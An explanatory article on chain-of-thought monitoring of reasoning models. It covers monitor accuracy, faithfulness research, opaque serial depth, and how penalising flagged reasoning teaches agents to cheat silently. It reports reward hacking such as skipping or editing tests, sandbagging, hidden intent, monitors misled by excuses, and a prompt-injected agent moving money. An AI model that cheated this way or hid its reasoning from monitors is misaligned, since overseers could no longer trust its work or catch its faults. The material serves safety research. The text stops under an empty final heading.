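# Chain-of-thought monitoring when providers hide or summarise model reasoning

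## What a chain of thought is and what a monitor does with it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a reasoning model, a kind of large language model, writes before it answers a question or takes an action. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second automated system, usually another language model, to read that text and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The company that trains a model can read all of this text, but its customers mostly get a summary or nothing. The exception is an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone who runs it can read the full chain of thought.

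Chain-of-thought monitoring is a new technique. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it wrote that it might one day monitor the chain of thought, and that users would see only a model-written summary. A year later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from rival laboratories, urged developers to consider how their decisions affect this kind of monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening.

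### What training rewards

An ordinary language model starts its reply immediately, writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes out its working, which is often far longer than the reply. It may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, the reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, which answers directly, solved 12%. o1's accuracy also rose as it spent more time reasoning.

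Before reasoning models, people got models to work step by step by asking them to. Korbak and colleagues think this older kind of chain is less trustworthy, because it is ordinary output, which training has pushed to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model learns to produce its chain through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, OpenAI says this training teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their own errors.

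The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe, which makes the mechanism easy to follow. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward had two parts. One depended on whether the final answer was right. The other depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. Neither part looked at what the reasoning said. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared the reward $r_i$ of each response with the rewards of the whole group:

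$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the right responses more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. This includes the reasoning tokens, even though the reasoning is graded only by the answer it led to.

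The chain of thought is worth reading because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it can contain things that training punishes in the output, including intent to misbehave. A model may lose reward for saying in its answer that it has cheated, but it loses none for writing the same thing in its reasoning.

Real models fit this description to varying degrees. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with an added reward for the proportion of words in the target language. It also added a safety score that covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Both additions act directly on the chain of thought, though only lightly.

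### An agent that skips its tests

Most experiments on monitoring involve coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness gives the model a task, runs any commands the model writes (its tool calls), returns the results, and repeats until the model replies without a command. Developers build training tasks for these agents from real software projects. Each task has a description of a fault and a set of tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The model earns the reward by passing the tests.

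However, a model can pass the tests without repairing the code correctly. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Gui lists the known tricks in coding: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the particular inputs the tests use, and ending the program early with a signal that it succeeded. In the arithmetic above, a hack that passes the tests earns the same +1.73 as an honest solution, and training reinforces the whole response, including the sentences that planned the hack. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) presents coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, and frontier models frequently passed them.

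The example used from here on is a real run from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that training against a monitor taught a model to hide its intent. The model in this run had not received that training. The agent had a partly written program and an instruction to make all the program's unit tests pass. It added a function to a configuration file that the testing tool loads before it runs anything. The function skipped every test, so none failed.

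What someone else can learn about this run depends on their access level, that is, on how much of the model's text reaches them.

| Access level | What the reader sees of the test-skipping run |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The plan in the model's own words, ending "This should skip all tests", and then the code that carries it out |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter text, usually by another model, perhaps "Adjusting the test configuration to handle an unimplemented component", and then the code |
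| Actions and outputs only | Three new lines of code, whose skip message blames an unimplemented component called BuildTool |

The summary in the middle row is invented to show how a paraphrase could sound fair but leave out the plan. A better summary would include it.

A careful engineer might object to the three lines without seeing any reasoning, but could still have doubts. Programmers do sometimes switch off tests for a part that nobody has written yet, and that is the reason given in the skip message. The raw reasoning removes the doubt, because it shows that the aim is to skip all the tests and that the missing component is only the excuse to give. Reasoning also helps when there is a lot of code to check. OpenAI observes that a deliberately planted bug may be very difficult to find by reading 10,000 lines of new code, and that a sentence such as "Let's hack" in the reasoning makes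 the job much easier.

### From transcript to flag

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, built a prototype test of monitors. As is typical, the monitor receives the task the agent was supposed to do, an instruction on what to look for, and a transcript of the run. A CoT monitor's transcript includes the reasoning, while an action-only monitor sees only the tool calls and outputs. Some developers also test a monitor that reads only the reasoning. The monitor can be a general-purpose model; OpenAI used GPT-4o with a simple prompt in its 2025 experiments.

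The monitor then returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the run deserves a flag. METR set the threshold for flagging so that 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its assigned task, would be flagged. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12, so a run could be flagged even if the monitor rated it as very probably innocent. A score therefore means little until someone has checked how that monitor scores honest work by that agent.

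Korbak and colleagues list three things the system can do after a flag: block the response, replace it with a safer action, or pass the run on for closer review. For the test-skipping agent, that could mean holding back the change, making the agent try again with the test setup locked, or asking an engineer to look at the three lines. AISI says monitors are meant to stop an agent before it can do harm, which only works if the monitor keeps pace with the agent. A monitor that reads the transcripts a day later can still explain an incident. The monitor also has to be switched on. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recall that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its CoT monitoring would likely have caught the activity had it been running.

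A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad runs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags. For *Truthgate*, a preprint from a small laboratory, Ghosh (2026) collected 55 runs in which Claude models had cheated on impossible coding tasks and 202 in which they had honestly passed ordinary ones. A language model acting as monitor flagged all 55 cheats and 5 of the honest runs, for a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 2.5%. A set of fixed rules, which checked for things like edited test files, flagged 27 of the 55 cheats, or 49%, and also 5 honest runs. The language model's false alarms were all responses to things the agent had actually done. In three of them the agent had bent its code to fit a faulty test, and in the other two it had tried to install a software package.

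Lowering a monitor's threshold for flagging runs raises both the share of bad runs it catches and its false positive rate. Because most runs are innocent, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. METR (2025) used a large set of labelled transcripts and found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a hack, a monitor with a 90% catch rate catches 90 and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. METR considers such monitors useful where people have time to review false alarms, but sees a lot of room for improvement where they don't. A high false positive rate does less damage if a flag merely makes the agent try again and the retry takes little time or compute.

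How much the reasoning adds to all this depends on the misbehaviour. Ghosh's monitor had none to read, because Anthropic's programming interface (API) leaves the reasoning out by default, and it still caught every cheat: each one sat in plain view in the code. METR's 2025 results agree. Reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, but it was key to detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, since an agent that fails on purpose can leave behind the same outputs as one that just fails. In METR's 2026 work, agents had to carry out a second task in secret. With GPT-5 as the agent, and counting only the runs in which the secret task succeeded, monitors caught 52% from actions and outputs and 80% once they could read the raw reasoning as well. (METR's own summary of this work puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, which does not match the 28 in its detailed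 results.)

Giving a monitor more text can also make it worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked another for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A likely explanation is that the reasoning included a plausible excuse and the monitor accepted it. Raw reasoning contains everything a summary of it could, so the problem was probably how the monitor weighed the text.

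### Who wants to read the reasoning

The developer is in the easiest position because it has the raw reasoning from both training and use. When a monitor flags an agent that skips its tests, the developer can also fix the scoring so that skipping them no longer raises the agent's score.

A business that rents the model needs to know only whether the repaired program works and can go to customers. It sees whatever the provider returns, which for Ghosh included no reasoning by default. But it can also check the code and the tool calls, and ask the model what it did. When Ghosh requested a final report, the models admitted the cheat in all 55 cases. Without the request, the two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. Asking worked for plain cheats by models that answered honestly, but a business can hardly count on it with an agent that is trying to hide what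 it did.

Outside evaluators who want to check whether a model got its test scores legitimately and whether the developer's safety claims are true depend on agreements with each company for access to the model's reasoning. For its 2026 comparison, METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning from OpenAI, but only summaries of the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to the reasoning helped monitors less with Claude than with GPT-5. METR suggests the summaries as one possible cause. Another is that monitors caught Claude very often even without its reasoning.

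A regulator needs evidence that it can check without taking the developer's word. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give governments, evaluators and accredited researchers access to the raw reasoning under clear terms. They do not ask for public access, and they accept two reasons for withholding the text: rival companies could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

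When misbehaviour leaves little trace in an agent's actions, the raw reasoning is the best evidence available, but most parties with a reason to read it do not have access to it.

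## The 2025 case for keeping model reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025 and revised it that December. Its 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI, METR, Apollo Research (an evaluation group) and several other organisations. They signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. They make a fairly modest case, recommending monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

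### Needing to write and tending to write

The 2025 case for keeping reasoning readable includes two reasons to expect that a monitor will find something to read. The first, necessity, is that a model can't complete some tasks unless it writes out its reasoning. If the most dangerous things an agent could do are among those tasks, it can't do them without leaving text behind. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

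A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is a weaker support for monitoring than its need to do so. It might stop because of training, or because it learns that someone is reading, but it can't leave out a step it needs to finish the task.

Models have written "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, and one that followed instructions hidden in a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The agent that skipped its tests was probably showing propensity, since a capable coding model could write those three lines without planning them first.

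Necessity also helps only if causing serious harm requires extensive reasoning. The authors think this likely for many of the worst cases, such as sabotage or a model copying itself off its developer's servers, because these require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they leave the question open. As people trust agents with more important work, some harmful actions may require no more reasoning than routine ones.

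### Why a transformer must write to reason at length

The argument for necessity comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token $t$ in the text so far, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) at every layer $l$, using the vectors one layer below for that token and all earlier ones:

$$h_t^{\,l} = F_l\left(h_1^{\,l-1},\, h_2^{\,l-1},\, \dots,\, h_t^{\,l-1}\right)$$

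The layer number on the left is always one higher than the numbers on the right, so information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but never down. The model chooses its next token at the top layer, $L$, and that token enters the stack again at the bottom, which is the only way information from higher layers can get back to lower ones.

Suppose a model has 60 layers. If it answers immediately, it can do at most 60 layers of sequential computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, however long the prompt is. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can do about 60,000 layers.

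Each layer does an enormous number of calculations at once, so the limit matters only for work that can't be split up. A computer can add eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven by adding them in pairs. Planning a long series of decisions probably can't be split this way. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard form of the planning problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, build on earlier proofs that without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, roughly those that circuits of constant depth can solve.

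Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand that chain. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. The claim that people can understand the chain rests on training, because a model that learned language from human writing tends to use words as people do.

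The property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. An agent might write pages of honest debugging in its chain of thought, because it needs to write that down, but decide to skip the tests in a step short enough to happen inside the network without appearing in the text. The architecture also does not stop a model from giving its words private meanings that no reader could decode.

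### Measuring how much can stay unwritten

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much reasoning can stay inside the network, because it isn't obvious what counts as a layer in a new design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replace it with opaque serial depth. They break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and draw it as a circuit. The depth of the network is then

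$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit from input to output. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which would make sophisticated reasoning look shallow. For opaque serial depth, the count starts again wherever the path passes through something a person can read, such as a written token.

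Their smallest example is a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes 4, because it must also add four numbers, which needs two rounds. The output takes 3, for a total of 9. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps for a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. At the maximum length, the model takes at most 11,662 steps.

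Other designs behave very differently. In the table, $D$ is the size of the vectors, $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps, and $O(\cdot)$ means "up to a constant factor".

| Design | What carries intermediate results forward | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from token to token | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
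| Latent chain of thought | Hidden vectors instead of written tokens | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Vectors that persist between queries | None in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, the bound would rise from about 11,700 to about 11.7 million. The higher figure applies only if nobody can read the hidden vectors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat as uncertain. Deciding what counts as readable is the weak point of the method, and they admit it takes judgement.

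In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule for deciding whether text counts as readable. Text qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, nobody has since added new symbols to the model's vocabulary, and nobody has changed the model to treat the text as code for something else. By their count, which uses slightly different basic operations, no open-weight reasoning model has an opaque serial depth above 17,000 steps, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

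The depth of closed models is harder to judge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the position paper, has said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra could still be two or three times deeper than the models just before it. They think extra depth might help explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

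Depth measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, not whether the written part makes sense. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable even if later training garbles it, so that developers can calculate the depth before training.

### Four threats

The position paper names four ways the reasoning could become less useful to a monitor. Depth captures only one of them, new architectures. Besides latent reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues discuss looped transformers, which run their results through the same layers several times. A developer could replace 120 layers with two passes through 60 without changing the depth, but could then increase it by adding more passes.

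Scaling up reinforcement learning could make models' reasoning less like ordinary language. Before reasoning models, training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. Rewarding only the final result does not specifically encourage legible reasoning, and earlier research found that language models can drift away from legible English under such rewards. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese may be a mild example.

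Developers can also train the reasoning directly, for instance by rewarding chains that are shorter, follow a certain style or contain nothing offensive. The text may then reveal less about how the model makes decisions. The main evidence for this is an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to hide its intent. Korbak and colleagues don't want to rule out such training, because it might also teach models to reason more safely.

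Finally, training pressure can reach the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their opinion of it may influence their ratings. Even fixing a flaw that a monitor has found carries some risk. If a developer reads about the test-skipping trick in the agent's reasoning and locks the test files, that trick stops working, but tricks the agent never wrote about survive. Over many training runs, the developer could inadvertently select for models whose reasoning reveals little.

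### What the authors ask of developers

Korbak and colleagues recommend that frontier developers create evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and use the results when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version if its model becomes harder to monitor during training, or accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a method that makes the model behave much better. Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score, and they say that nobody yet knows what level would be enough for safety. A developer could therefore follow all three recommendations and still release a model that is hard to monitor, as long as it measured the monitorability and explained its decision.

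The paper takes no position on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who see it could notice and report problems, but a company that shows it to the public has legal and reputational motives to train it to look safe. The paper warns about this kind of direct training.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adopted much of this in a January 2026 issue brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers publish evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. Its advice on training and architecture is firmer than the position paper's. The Forum says that, all else equal, developers should not train reasoning to "look nice". It says they should also prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal computation directly. These norms are voluntary,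 and the Forum says other considerations may override them.

The Forum does not recommend public disclosure and gives only the argument against it, which is that developers should be free from outside pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. As an industry body, the Forum has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Korbak and colleagues also take the argument seriously.

### The faithfulness objection

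All of this assumes that the written reasoning at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness, and many researchers take it for granted. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that models often leave the hint out.

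The result depends heavily on the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports that, in Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an expert's opinion 60% of the time and leaked grading code 0% of the time. The second figure matters more for monitoring because using leaked grading code is much like reward hacking.

Some of the apparent concealment is due to chance. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same multiple-choice questions twice, without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a test with hints that pointed to the right answers, those 16 would look like secret use of a hint. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing among all the options, but not for guessing among those left after a model has ruled some out.

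Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that leaving something out isn't the same as misrepresenting it. A network does many calculations at once, and a short text can report only some of them. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came without any mention of the hint. When they sampled each question repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in marks beside the options.

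So only some omissions look like mere brevity. The distinction is of little use to a monitor, because it has to judge the current run, and a mention in another attempt doesn't help with that.

### When an incomplete trace is enough

METR's own reply is more useful for monitoring. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires it, and asking whether the scratchpad contains enough information to catch misbehaviour.

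To test this, METR collected 199 difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as one that gave it as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue when it had to answer immediately. All three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial to decode, so the models did not need to write anything about them.

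METR then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This is a looser standard than Anthropic's. In METR's invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The example passes despite the false story about the dream, because the model shows the calculation. Even with hard clues, models didn't reliably admit to using them.

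For the monitoring test, METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the solution was genuine. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It still caught about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue needed no reasoning. A likely reason is that a model that can't solve a problem also can't write a convincing solution to it.

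These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. The honest runs came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have detected other differences. METR also had to use a strange prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the study tested whether models could evade a monitor while succeeding at tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to do both. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* concludes that influences a model doesn't write down can nudge it into some harmful behaviour, but can't support complex scheming.

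### Where the reply stops working

This defence covers only behaviour that is difficult for the model. METR lists simpler behaviours that may not appear in the reasoning, such as flattering the user, behaving slightly differently during a test, or taking an applicant's protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé. It suggests making such behaviour harder, for example by questioning two copies of a model, which would then have to coordinate their lies. The defence also covers less as no-CoT capability (how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning) grows. A later model may not need to write out its reasoning for a task that requires it today.

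The text can also become a worse record when problems get harder. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems for which a program can check every step. The training examples had at most 15 operations and contained only valid reasoning. The share of the models' correct answers that came with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Some of those answers were probably lucky, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. But just over half of the invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity at some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

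In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training example, and the models learned to write scrambled text. On problems with 15 operations, these models scored 75%, while models that wrote no reasoning scored 25%. Text can therefore serve as a model's working memory even when much of it is unreadable to anyone else. The researchers did not measure faithfulness or the accuracy of a monitor, and they warn against applying results from such small models directly to frontier systems.

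A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make METR's models do this, but the results looked so odd that the monitor still caught them. However, METR tried only prompting, and says its results can't show that the models lack the ability. Training is a more serious test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer can in principle hide a computation undetectably inside innocent-looking text, and they expect fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually work.

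## How training against a monitor teaches a model to hide its intent

A developer can unintentionally train a model to hide its reasoning. Suppose a CoT monitor keeps finding plans to cheat in an agent's reasoning, and the developer tries to discourage cheating by lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags something. The agent may keep cheating and just stop writing the plans down. Researchers call this obfuscated reasoning, where the text looks harmless but the misbehaviour continues.

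### Two ways to avoid the penalty

Suppose the developer gives each attempt at a coding task the reward

$$R = S - \lambda M$$

where $S$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, $M$ is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Cheating itself appears nowhere in the formula, because a developer who could detect every cheat automatically wouldn't need the monitor. A model can keep $M$ at 0 by working honestly. It can also keep it at 0 by cheating without writing anything the monitor would flag.

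If a way of behaving passes the tests with probability $p$, and the monitor flags it with probability $f$, its average reward is $p - \lambda f$. With invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$, the options look like this:

| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Monitor flags it | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cheating with a written plan | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
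| Cheating silently | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Assuming that planning helps, silent cheating passes less often than cheating with a plan. The model does best by cheating openly until the penalty is added. Open cheating then earns nothing, and silent cheating earns more than twice as much as honest work.

Raising the penalty doesn't help here, because the monitor flags honest work and silent cheating equally often and a larger $\lambda$ costs both the same. Honest work beats silent cheating only if

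$$\lambda\,(f_{\text{silent}} - f_{\text{honest}}) > p_{\text{silent}} - p_{\text{honest}}$$

For honest work to earn more with $\lambda = 1$, the monitor would have to flag more than 45% of the silent cheats, which is hard when the reasoning doesn't mention them. Honest work also earns more if the cheat is hard to carry out without a written plan. For example, if silent cheating passed the tests only 30% of the time, it would earn 0.25.

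Training moves a model toward silent cheating gradually. Assuming no false alarms, a group of 16 attempts scored by DeepSeek's method might contain four honest solutions, one silent cheat, eight open cheats that pass the tests but trigger the monitor, and three failures. The honest solutions and the silent cheat each earn a reward of 1, which gives them an advantage of about +1.48. The rest earn 0 and get about −0.67. Training therefore reinforces the silent cheat exactly as much as each honest solution. Honest solutions outnumber it four to one here, so the penalty mostly encourages honest solutions. The balance can shift toward silent cheating later if it also works on tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

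The penalty might also reduce cheating directly. Baker, Huizinga and their OpenAI colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a language model continues its own text. Once it has written that it will try to skip some tests, cheating is a more natural continuation than an honest fix. Without that sentence, cheating may become less likely. The team ran an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

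### Reading a frontier model's reasoning during training

Before penalising anything, Baker and colleagues measured how much seeing the agent's reasoning helps a monitor. The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The monitor was GPT-4o, which is much weaker at programming, and it read the agent's transcripts during training. The team ran it both as a CoT monitor and as an action-only monitor.

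Two cheats spread to nearly every task. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it skipped the tests. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and score the monitors against the results.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
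| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and raw reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that matched the text search. This figure probably understates the true precision of both monitors, because they were looking for any kind of cheating, and a correct flag on a cheat the search didn't match counts as a mistake. The monitor with access to the reasoning found some runs where the agent wrote placeholder code because the tests were weak, and others where it recovered the reference solution from files accidentally left in the environment.

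The researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, but the monitor detected the skipped tests first. The researchers then repaired the faulty tasks, and both cheats quickly became rare. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, also caught some of the cheating, but far less.

The 95% figure applies to two cheats that anyone can search for once they know about them. Baker and colleagues say they came across few cheats that the monitor missed, but they hadn't looked systematically.

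### Penalising the reasoning

For the next experiment, the team trained a less advanced model on the same kind of coding task and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. After each attempt, the researchers restored the original tests and counted the solution as cheating if it had passed the edited tests but failed the originals. This check misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but the agent learned to edit the tests more easily than it learned any other cheat.

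One agent trained on the test results alone. It cheated more as training went on, and it wrote about the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every cheat. The monitor received no training, so its success came from the agent becoming more explicit.

The other agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. (This is nearly the formula above with $\lambda = 1$, except that a flag does not further reduce the reward for an attempt that fails the tests.) This agent produced more honest solutions throughout training and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's catch rate fell to nearly zero.

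In a transcript OpenAI published, the penalised agent considers several possible faults in the code, settles on one, and mentions at the end that it could either fix the code or adapt the test. It then replaces the test's only check with a line that does nothing. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably take it for ordinary debugging.

The gain from light pressure is clearest when the monitor was used as a filter. The researchers let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first solution that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions under this filter than the unpenalised agent did, without producing more cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, cheats from the penalised agent began to pass the filter much more often, while the rate for the unpenalised agent stayed low.

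Midway through training, the filter often rejected all 32 attempts by the agent trained without a penalty, leaving no solution to use. But a developer who sees 32 rejections in a row at least knows that something is wrong. The penalised agent could always get a solution accepted, whether or not it was honest, so the developer would get no such warning.

Without an independent check for cheating, a developer who applies the penalty can't tell when to stop before the turning point, because the number of flags falls whether the agent has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues could see the turning point only because they had built tasks that allowed such a check. They recommend leaving the reasoning alone and accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning that the resulting model may be somewhat less capable or cost more to run.

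This advice conflicts with an older idea in AI safety, process supervision, in which the steps of a model's reasoning are graded as well as the result. Its supporters argue that a model graded only on results can reach them by bad methods, and the research group Ought described process supervision as "safety by construction". Penalising flagged reasoning is a form of process supervision, and here it made the reasoning less informative. But Baker and colleagues suggest that grading only part of the reasoning might keep some of the benefit.

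The set-up also made hiding unusually easy. OpenAI says the agent could get away with such a simple cheat only because the monitor couldn't see its edits. A monitor that saw the edit would almost certainly have detected that the test no longer checked anything. Disabling one check also takes very little planning. Baker and colleagues think more complex cheats could be much harder to carry out without writing about them, though they expect models to get better at this.

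### Reproductions on other models

OpenAI used its own models and tasks, so outsiders couldn't simply rerun the experiment. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reproduces the effect on open models in two environments. One is a set of basic programming problems that a model can solve honestly. The other, Largest Island, gives a reward that a model can earn only by cheating. Training with a joint reward for the task and for satisfying the monitor again produced models that kept cheating while their reasoning looked harmless.

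The programming problems are the stronger evidence, because the models could also have scored honestly. In Largest Island, honest work earns no reward, so a model can score only by cheating. The same paper reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could still detect the cheating after the text stopped revealing it.

Skaf and colleagues (2025) also got obfuscation when they penalised certain content in a model's reasoning, according to Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. The effect therefore isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. These experiments provide less evidence about how much training pressure causes obfuscation, or whether a frontier model could hide something complicated.

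### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

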